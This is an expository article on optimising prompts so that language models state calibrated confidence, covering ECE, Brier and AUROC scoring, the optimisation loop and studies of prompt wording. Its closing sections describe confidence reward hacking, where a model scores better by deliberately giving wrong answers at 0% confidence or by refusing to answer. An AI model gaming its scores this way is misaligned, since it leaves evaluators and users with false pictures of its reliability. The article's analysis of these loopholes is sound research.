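# Iterative prompt optimisation for calibrated confidence in language models

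## What calibrated confidence is and how a prompt is optimised for it

Iterative prompt optimisation for calibrated confidence is a way to get a language model to report, with each answer, a probability of being right that matches how often it is right. Only the prompt changes, not the model. A program runs the model on questions with known answers and scores its reported confidence, a second model uses the score to rewrite the prompt, and the cycle repeats. The methods draw on older research on measuring a model's confidence and on searching automatically for prompts that raise accuracy.

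A model's *stated confidence* (many papers call it verbalized confidence) is the probability it writes in its reply. Getting it takes one extra instruction. A typical instruction, from *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 200 multiple-choice questions, is to give a whole number from 0 to 100, with 100 defined as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options.

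Token probabilities also carry information about a language model's certainty. These are the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it produces text. Many commercial services do not expose them, so the recipient sees only the text of the reply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add hedging and refusals as a further signal, and point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

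### Calibration and how to score it

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer. It is also separate from accuracy. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to check.

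Take an invented model that answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points too high |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points too high |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points too low |

Its average confidence is 76% and its accuracy is 64%, so it is overconfident by 12 percentage points overall, although slightly underconfident in the bottom row.

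*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses such a table into one number. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. For the invented model this gives 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.14, where 0 is a perfect score.

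The *Brier score* needs no bins. It compares each confidence $p_i$ with the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squared differences:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so confident errors account for most of the total. The invented model scores 0.25, the same as it would get by reporting 50% confidence every time. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability.

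*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) concerns ranking only. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

where $p^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $p^{-}$ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 means no ranking ability. The invented model gets 0.57. Ties matter a good deal in practice, because models tend to use only a handful of round numbers.

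### Why a default prompt is not enough

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number looked promising at first. After learning to predict text, chat models are trained further, often on human ratings of their replies, and this tends to damage the calibration of their token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) tested whether stated confidence held up better. Using factual questions from three datasets, it compared the stated confidence of five chat models with their underlying probabilities, estimated by sampling ten answers per question. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ECE was 0.078 with the sampled probabilities and 0.024 with stated confidence.

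The result had exceptions. Claude 1 did worse on science exam questions when it stated a single confidence (an ECE of 0.265 against 0.216). On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.350. This was better than the 0.445 for sampled probabilities, but both are too poorly calibrated to rely on.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, measured stated confidence against the ideal rather than against another signal, and found much worse results. With a plain prompt, the models they tested mostly gave values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of 5, whether or not the answer was right. Averaged over eight datasets, ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 down to 0.18 for GPT-4. AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, so even GPT-4's confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. They also tried several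 other prompts, and none was best everywhere. When told to reason step by step about grade-school mathematics, GPT-4 got 93.6% right and gave every answer 100% confidence. Its ECE was a respectable 0.064, but its confidence couldn't help identify the errors because it was the same for every answer.

These models are now old. ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, ran 15 later ones three times each on its 200 questions. Its yardstick is a guesser who picks one of four options at random and always says 25%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. A selection:

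| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

The best models clearly improve on the results Xiong and colleagues found. They also match the human tester, though a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question is a weak baseline. But newer models are not always better calibrated. Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation to whether they were right. If it had given every answer 55%, its own accuracy, its Brier score would have been about 0.25 instead of 0.367.

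Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in the benchmark, while Flash-Lite was badly overconfident. An instruction to be more cautious would probably improve Flash-Lite's calibration and worsen Opus's. This seems to me the best reason to fit the prompt to each model using scored results, instead of using one wording for all of them.

The prompt can change how much confidence a model states. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense gave models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer either appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation or came from the user. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, six open-weight models stated on average 18 percentage points more confidence when the answer appeared as their own. The effect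 ranged from under 2 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 35 for the larger Qwen3 model. For GPT-5.2 it was 11 points.

The four options in the same experiment were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have summed to 100%. But when the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average sum ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. Because they asked about every option, including ones the model would never have chosen, their ECE values are not comparable with those above.

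### The optimisation loop

Most methods share the same basic structure. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that includes confidence. One of its tasks, HotPotQA, is a good example. Its questions require the model to combine facts from several passages.

1. Someone writes a *seed prompt*. For HotPotQA it told the model to reason from the passages and to report a confidence between 0 and 1, with no advice on how to choose that number.
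2. The program runs the *target model*, the one whose prompt is under revision, on the *optimisation set*, a collection of questions with known answers. It records each answer and its stated confidence.
3. It scores the results, for example by accuracy and Brier score.
4. An *optimiser model* reads the scores, often along with some of the errors, and writes a revised prompt.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out or the score stops improving.
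6. The program runs the candidate prompts on a *development set* of other questions and keeps the best one.
7. It runs that prompt once on a *test set* that has played no part so far. This is the result to report.

In symbols, if the loop has produced prompts $p_0, \dots, p_T$, the choice in step 6 is

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p_t}\ \Phi(p_t; D_{\text{dev}})$$

where $D_{\text{dev}}$ is the development set and $\Phi$ is a single number that combines whatever the designer cares about. It might reward accuracy and subtract the Brier score.

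The optimised prompt for HotPotQA was many times longer than the seed prompt and included a confidence scale. The model was to report 0.85 if exactly one unambiguous passage supported the answer, about 0.55 if there was support but some ambiguity, about 0.35 if the support was partial, and 0.25 or less if it was tenuous.

The three sets need not be large. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used 300, 300 and 500 questions for HotPotQA, and only 123, 123 and 122 for a set of mathematics problems. The sets do need to be separate, because an optimiser model that has read the errors on the optimisation set can write rules that suit those questions and few others. Choosing among candidates also adds bias. With 300 questions and 60% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is nearly 3 points, so the best of ten equally good prompts will usually look better than it is. The last prompt is not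 a safe choice either, because in these experiments performance on the development set rose early and then levelled off or fluctuated, while the prompts tended to grow from round to round.

The optimisation loop was built to improve accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE, in which a model proposes instructions from a few solved examples and the program keeps those that score best. Further rounds of proposals added so little that APE omits them by default. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023), a model writes criticisms of the prompt based on its errors, then edits the prompt accordingly. The paper calls these criticisms textual gradients, after the quantities that guide neural network training, and aims to improve F1, an accuracy-like score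 for classification. The name is still used, although *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that such methods often help without behaving as the analogy suggests. OPRO, from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), shows the optimiser model earlier prompts with their accuracies and asks for a better one. MIPRO, from *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), searches over instructions and solved examples together, and raised accuracy by as much as 13%. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) revises prompts after written reflection on what went wrong, and selects them by the task's own score.

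None of these methods usually targeted calibration, which is also neglected well beyond prompt optimisation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give the Brier score to the optimiser model and use it in choosing the final prompt, but their instructions to the optimiser model prioritise task performance and allow calibration improvements only where they do not reduce task performance.

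## How far wording alone moves stated confidence

An optimiser model can rewrite every part of a prompt that affects stated confidence: the scale, whether the target model gives its confidence with the answer or afterwards, how many guesses it makes, whether it reasons first, and any warning about overconfidence. Researchers have tried most of these changes by hand, usually one at a time. Their results give a rough idea of how far an automatic search could move stated confidence.

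### The scale

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They told each model to "rate your confidence as an integer between" two limits. The prompt always defined the lower limit as "no confidence at all" and the upper one as "absolute certainty", so only the numbers changed.

On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence in 68% of cases but was right in only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95% and was right in 85% of those cases. The clustering that Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 persists in these models.

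A somewhat coarser scale gave a lower ECE:

| ECE by scale | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 0–10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0–20 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0–50 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0–100 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

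Every model had its lowest ECE on the 0–20 scale, 0.02 to 0.04 below its ECE on the 0–100 scale. But part of this gain probably comes from how ECE bins answers. When most answers share two or three values, a small shift in the bin edges can move a large share of them into a different bin. On MMLU, with ten bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With bins that each held the same number of answers, it was 0.051 and 0.048. Llama 4 Maverick's gain shrank similarly, from 0.033 to 0.003.

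The 0–20 scale also did best on the metacognitive efficiency ratio, a measure from signal detection theory of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones after adjusting for task difficulty. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Maverick, so the benefit seems real but modest.

Models adapted badly to unusual scales. When Dai and Wang raised the lower limit to 60, the models kept giving numbers near the top, as if the scale still began at 0. A reply of 90 is only three quarters of the way up a scale from 60 to 100, so it indicates less confidence than it would on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2's efficiency ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies fell clearly outside the range, and 58% to 68% were multiples of five, which make up only about a fifth of the numbers on that scale.

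Changing the scale can also affect how many replies can be read. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) mainly asked five small open-weight models for a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. They repeated the test with whole numbers from 0 to 100, this time keeping only replies that contained the label "Probability:". Llama 3 8B left the label out so often that only 26% of its replies were kept, compared with at least 99% for each of the other models. An optimiser that rewrites the output format can change which answers get a score.

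### The wording of the answer

Stated confidence depends on how the answer is worded, even when the instruction stays the same. Kim and Kang filled in the answer in each model's reply and had the model add only the probability. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, the models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both were correct. The standard form is closer to what the models would have written.

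The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was smaller than that. On average, a correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer got less confidence in 22% of pairs and exactly the same in 46%. The models did give low confidence, 0.183 on average, to obviously wrong answers taken from unrelated questions. An instruction seemingly unrelated to confidence, such as one to give full names, could therefore shift the scores without improving any answer.

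In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of estimating confidence on eight older open-weight models and found that paraphrasing or translating a fact often made the estimates unstable.

### When to ask, and for how many guesses

Researchers can ask a model for its confidence together with the question or in a second message, after it has answered. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, compared these two approaches on three models that read images as well as text. They asked only whether the model was certain or uncertain. Their main measure, alignment, is the share of answers on which the model was either certain and right or uncertain and wrong.

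They also tried two additions to the single-message prompt: an instruction to analyse the question step by step, and a threat that the model would be "punished if the answer is not right but you say certain".

| Alignment (%) | Dataset | Single message | With threat | With reasoning | Second message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Dyn-VQA | 76 | 71 | 78 | 33 |
| | Visual7W | 58 | 55 | 61 | 55 |
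| | MMMU Pro | 49 | 50 | 68 | 56 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Dyn-VQA | 53 | 49 | 54 | 25 |
| | Visual7W | 41 | 42 | 39 | 42 |
| | MMMU Pro | 25 | 37 | 24 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | Dyn-VQA | 65 | 71 | 64 | 20 |
| | Visual7W | 28 | 35 | 55 | 48 |
| | MMMU Pro | 27 | 31 | 38 | 42 |

Each dataset had only 500 or 550 questions, so differences of two or three points mean little, but many of the differences are much larger, and they go in both directions. Asking in a second message lowered all three models' scores by 29 points or more on Dyn-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge and several steps of reasoning. It helped all three on MMMU Pro, a set of expert-level questions. The threat made Qwen2.5-VL more overconfident on Dyn-VQA, where the share of answers that were certain but wrong rose from 14% to 21%. Asking the models to reason first produced some of the largest gains, but it also changes the answers,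 so part of the gain may not come from better judgement of them.

Ding and colleagues also began the second message with "I don't think your answer is right", and LLaVA then rejected all its answers. Its alignment on Dyn-VQA rose to 90% because about 90% of those answers were wrong. A search that maximised alignment would select this prompt, even though rejecting every answer doesn't help the user decide which ones to trust.

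Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tried a similar range of prompts on questions about medical images, mostly radiology scans. They compared a plain request for confidence with prompts that asked for reasoning first, threatened a penalty, asked for confidence in words, or asked for it in a second message. On average across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, none of the alternatives consistently improved calibration, and several made it worse.

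Asking for several guesses was the partial exception. A typical wording is "Provide your K best guesses and the confidence that each is correct", where K is small. The idea is that a model that has written down rival answers will leave some probability for them. On open-ended questions, this lowered ECE from 0.419 to 0.356, which is still very poor, and lengthened the average reply from 40 tokens to 92. Reasoning before answering took 141 tokens and brought little or no benefit.

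A broader study, *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025), compared four prompt styles across 12 models and four question-answering datasets, but it can't show which style improves stated confidence because only one style asked for it. The other three were a plain question, step-by-step reasoning, and a question preceded by solved examples. No method of estimating confidence was best in every case. Solved examples gave the best results most often, but mainly because they suited small separate models that Xia and colleagues had trained to predict whether an answer was right.

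It won the fewest comparisons of any method. Its ECE fell as accuracy rose, as one would expect if a model states much the same confidence on easy and hard questions. So a prompt can lower ECE by making more answers right, without changing the stated confidence.

### Warnings and advice

The largest collection of wordings comes from forecasting. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain request for a percentage with 37 variations on it. Four models from 2024 gave probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions about events that none of them could have seen in training. Here the probability is the answer itself rather than the model's confidence in a separate answer, but the Brier score works the same way.

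Most wording changes made almost no difference. Adding the sentence "Be cautious of overconfidence by carefully considering uncertainties in your prediction" changed the Brier score by 0.000. The best variation, which used frequencies in similar cases, lowered the score by 0.014, from a typical level of about 0.21. Starting from the historical frequency of similar events lowered it by 0.011. Neither improvement was statistically significant in the main analysis, although both were in a simpler one. A warning against round numbers, which might be expected to reduce clustering, raised the score by 0.011, though this could also be chance.

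Two prompt variations clearly made the forecasts less accurate. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning, updating an initial probability step by step as evidence comes in, raised the Brier score by 0.030. It also made the models more decisive, moving the average forecast from 13 to 20 percentage points away from 50%. Telling them to propose, evaluate and select among forecasts raised the score by 0.033.

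In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising wordings, borrowed prompts from earlier forecasting research, and used OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt generators. They also added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt gave a robust gain, and one written by expert human forecasters made the results significantly worse. This is evidence against the idea that a skilled person or a model can guess the right wording. It is weaker evidence against iterative optimisation, because the generators had no access to the outcomes of the forecasts.

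### Asking under cautious and confident instructions

A direct instruction about what confidence to state can have a much larger effect than general advice. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5 to "adopt a very cautious approach and assign low confidence to most of your answers" when counting objects in a list. Answers with 100% confidence were right about half the time with the ordinary prompt and about 90% of the time with the cautious one. With the cautious prompt, answers with 10% confidence were right about 10% of the time. AUROC rose by 29%, so the instruction did more than lower every confidence score by the same amount.

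SteerConf, the method built on this observation, doesn't look for a single best instruction. It asks each question five times, with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident, and combines the replies. If the average of the five confidences is $\mu$ and their standard deviation is $\sigma$, the combined confidence is

$$c = \mu \times \kappa_{\text{ans}} \times \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}$$

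where $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ is the share of the five replies that give the most common answer. The last factor is 1 when all five confidences are the same and falls as they spread out. The reasoning is that a model whose confidence barely moves under pressure in either direction probably has good grounds for it.

Suppose the five confidences are 40%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, and four of the five answers agree. The average is 74%, the agreement factor is 0.8 and the spread factor is about 0.77. Multiplying these gives a combined confidence of 46%, which another rule uses to choose one of the five answers.

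Zhou and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 with seven benchmarks. The best results were a 39.8% cut in ECE for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K and a 43.3% rise in AUROC for GPT-4 on object counting. The combined confidence can never be higher than the average, because neither of the two factors can exceed 1. That suits overconfident models like these. For a model that is already underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 was in ConfidenceBench, disagreement among the replies would lower confidence further unless the confident prompts had raised the average enough to compensate. The method needs five calls per question.

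### Re-asking is not prompt optimisation

Some work on "iterative prompting" is about re-asking, in which the model gets its own earlier answer back and tries the same question again, usually without being told whether that answer was right. In prompt optimisation, the target model instead answers every question afresh under each new prompt.

Simply asking a model whether it is sure can make both its accuracy and its calibration worse. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, had GPT-3.5 answer the multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA and then asked, "Are you sure?" After one follow-up, accuracy dropped from about 70% to about 45%, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.17 to 0.30. Every reply to the follow-up began with an apology, even when the model was abandoning a correct answer. In one example, the model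 correctly said that Canada is independent, then apologised and said that Canada is part of the United Kingdom.

These figures measure the probability of the answer token, not stated confidence, and they don't show that confidence rose. Accuracy fell by about 25 points while ECE rose by 13, so a model that was overconfident throughout could have become less confident on average and still been worse calibrated.

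The wording of the follow-up made a large difference. When Krishna and colleagues repeated the original question instead, apologies fell to 44% of replies, and accuracy rose from 69.1% to 74.2% over ten rounds. When they asked the model to gather relevant facts before answering again, it never apologised, and accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.7%. Neither wording produced the jump in calibration error.

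Huang, Li and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Accuracy*) studied a longer form of re-asking, in which a model writes feedback on its answer and then revises it. They tested two small Llama-based models on all 57 subjects of MMLU and again took confidence from token probabilities. Calibration tended to get worse over the rounds, and by the fifth round high-confidence answers were right less often than at the start. They name recalibration after every round as the best remedy in their abstract, but in their results a single recalibration at the end gives the lowest ECE.

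Neither study tests a prompt fitted to scored results. They do suggest that anyone designing such a prompt needs to test how an instruction to "double-check your answer" affects accuracy as well as confidence.

### What a search has to work with

Wording affects stated confidence enough to be worth optimising, but a wording that works for one model can fail for another. On Dyn-VQA, the same threat of punishment raised DeepSeek-VL2's alignment by 6 points and lowered Qwen2.5-VL's by 5. This supports repeating the prompt search when the model or the kind of question changes.

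Many of the gains are also small enough to be hidden by random variation. In the simpler of the two analyses by Schoenegger and colleagues, the frequency prompt improved the Brier score by an average of 0.019, but the standard deviation of the difference across forecasts was 0.114. For one model and 100 questions, that gives a standard error of about 0.011, so even the best of the 37 variations would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 300 questions, the standard error is still about 0.007.

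## The score that guides the optimisation

The optimiser model uses the score to guide how it rewrites the prompt, and the program uses it to choose which version to keep. A search over many prompts tends to find ones that raise the score, whether or not they make the stated confidence more useful.

Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so two prompts that produce the same answers get the same accuracy, even if one makes the model state 100% confidence every time. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on training a model to make decisions, notes that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one "trains the answer, not the probability". A search for better calibration therefore needs a score that depends on both correctness and stated confidence.

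### Proper and improper scores

Suppose an answer has probability $q$ of being right and the model states confidence $p$. The squared error is $(1-p)^2$ if the answer is right and $p^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Multiplying out both sides confirms that they are equal. The term $q(1-q)$ does not depend on the stated confidence, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p = q$. The model therefore gets its best expected score only by stating the true probability, which makes the Brier score proper.

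A linear reward looks just as sensible. It gives $p$ points for a right answer and $1-p$ for a wrong one, so confidence pays off when the answer is right and costs points when it is wrong. But its expected value is

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p) = (1-q) + (2q-1)p$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so the model maximises its average reward by stating 100% when the answer is more likely right than wrong, and 0% when it is more likely wrong. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.52 points on average and stating 100% earns 0.60. A search that used this reward would favour a prompt telling the model to round every confidence to 0% or 100%.

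*Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) gives the equivalent argument for the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is 1 minus the linear reward. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, describes the linear score as improper but still commonly used.

One proper alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is $-\ln p$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one, with lower values better. A wrong answer scores 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and infinity at 100%. Many models often state 100% confidence, so anyone using the log score has to cap the confidence just below that.

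Proper scores also differ in how they treat overconfidence and underconfidence. The Brier score penalises overstating the probability by 20 points as much as understating it by 20. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, studied proper scores without this symmetry. One of them gives $p$ points for a right answer and $p + \ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one. If the true probability is 70%, stating 90% instead lowers the expected score by 0.13 points, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. They used these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, and the models tended to err in the direction that the score penalised less. A prompt search could also use such a score if overconfidence is the main concern.

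### What goes into a Brier score

The same algebra splits the Brier score into three parts. Group the answers by stated confidence. Let $s_g$ be the share of all answers in group $g$, $c_g$ their confidence, $a_g$ their accuracy, and $a$ the overall accuracy. Applying the identity above to each group gives

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_g s_g (c_g - a_g)^2 + \sum_g s_g\, a_g(1-a_g)$$

The last sum is the variance of the outcomes within the groups. It equals their total variance, $a(1-a)$, minus the variance between groups. So, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives line by line, the Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, where

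$$\begin{aligned} \text{reliability} &= \sum_g s_g (c_g - a_g)^2 \\ \text{resolution} &= \sum_g s_g (a_g - a)^2 \\ \text{uncertainty} &= a(1-a) \end{aligned}$$

*Reliability*, despite its name, is the calibration error, so lower is better. It resembles ECE but squares the gaps. *Resolution* is high when accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels, which means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Uncertainty* depends only on accuracy. It equals the Brier score the model would get if it gave every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) considers a forecast useful only if its Brier score is below its uncertainty term, which requires resolution to exceed reliability.

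Three invented prompts, each tested on 100 questions, show how much the choice of score matters:

- Prompt A gets 70 answers right and always states 70%.
- Prompt B also gets 70 right. It states 90% on 60 questions, of which 50 are right, and 50% on the other 40, of which 20 are right.
- Prompt C gets 80 right and always states 100%.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
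|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| B | 70% | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.186 | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.210 |
| C | 80% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.160 |

A search that minimised ECE would choose A, whose confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. B has the best Brier score and AUROC. Its slight overconfidence at the 90% level adds 0.003 to its Brier score, while its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones lowers the score by 0.027.

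C also has a lower Brier score than A, but only because it gets more answers right. Its confidence carries no information about which answers are right and is 20 points too high on average. A constant forecast at C's accuracy would score 0.160, and C's score is 25% worse than that. B's score is 11% better than a constant forecast at B's accuracy. If a report gives only the fall in the Brier score, the improvement could therefore be in accuracy rather than confidence.

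Comparing Brier scores also requires a fair number of questions. If A and B get the same questions right, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.017 on 100 questions, so B's lead of 0.024 could be luck. With 300 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.010.

Even a proper score can only select among the behaviours that the model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward that included the Brier score. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's replies stated less than 50% confidence, and during training its stated confidence mostly moved between a few high values. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while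 its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A prompt search could get stuck in the same way if every candidate prompt leaves the model stating 90% or 95%.

### ECE on small samples

When the test is small, ECE can also be well above zero for a perfectly calibrated model. A model that states 70% and is right 70% of the time in the long run will sometimes get six answers right in a bin of ten, and sometimes eight. Both results count as a gap of 0.10 because ECE ignores the sign. The average gap is about 0.11 with ten answers in the bin, 0.07 with 30 and 0.04 with 100, although the true calibration error is zero.

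*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) traces the bias to this use of absolute values and notes that it can differ between models. The bias can differ between prompts for the same reason, and on small samples ECE favours prompts that produce little variety in confidence. For example, if a prompt's 100 answers fell evenly into ten bins, from 5% confidence to 95%, and were all perfectly calibrated, its measured ECE would average about 0.10. A prompt that gave all 100 answers a well-calibrated 70% would average about 0.04, so a search using ECE would usually choose it. But the first prompt's varied confidence is far more informative, and its expected Brier score is better, at 0.17 against 0.21.

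*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the bias also gets worse as calibration improves, so ECE is least trustworthy late in a successful search. Corrected versions estimate the bias and subtract it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* reports that its version comes closer to the true calibration error, especially with many bins or few answers. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends corrected versions for testing whether a model is calibrated, because tests using ordinary ECE reject well-calibrated models too often. Corrected versions can, however, give slightly negative values. The Brier score avoids this bias because it is an average over answers, but choosing the best-scoring prompt from many candidates can still favour one that scored well by luck.

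### Why accuracy has to be part of the score

Using the Brier score alone can reward prompts that stop the model from answering. For example, a prompt could tell the model to reply "unknown" to every question and state 0% confidence. If the program marks those replies as wrong, the Brier score and ECE are both a perfect 0. An optimiser model could unintentionally write a milder version of this prompt that still scores best. LLaVA got its 90% alignment score in much the same way, by rejecting all its answers.

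Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, dealt with the same loophole in reinforcement learning by adding a point for a right answer. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (p - y)^2$$

The extra point does not depend on the stated confidence, so stating an honest confidence still maximises the expected reward. That reward is then $q - q(1-q) = q^2$, which rises with the chance $q$ of being right, so there is nothing to gain from a deliberately wrong answer.

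If the Brier term has weight $k$, an answer with probability $q$ of being right has an expected reward of $q - kq(1-q)$ when the model reports its confidence honestly. Tan and colleagues show that this reward is safe only for $k$ up to 1. With $k = 2$, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.08, so the model scores higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. They call this confidence reward hacking, and in their experiments it appeared on some questions in ordinary datasets when the reward allowed it.

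No weight makes the log score safe to combine with accuracy, because its penalty has no upper limit. If the reward is accuracy minus the log score, a model earns a higher expected reward by giving up on a question whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) found that training with the log score in a single combined reward often produced a model that refused to answer and stated extremely low confidence. The problem went away when they separately rewarded the solution for being right and the confidence statement for being calibrated. The log score then worked well, though it took longer than the Brier score to reach the same accuracy.

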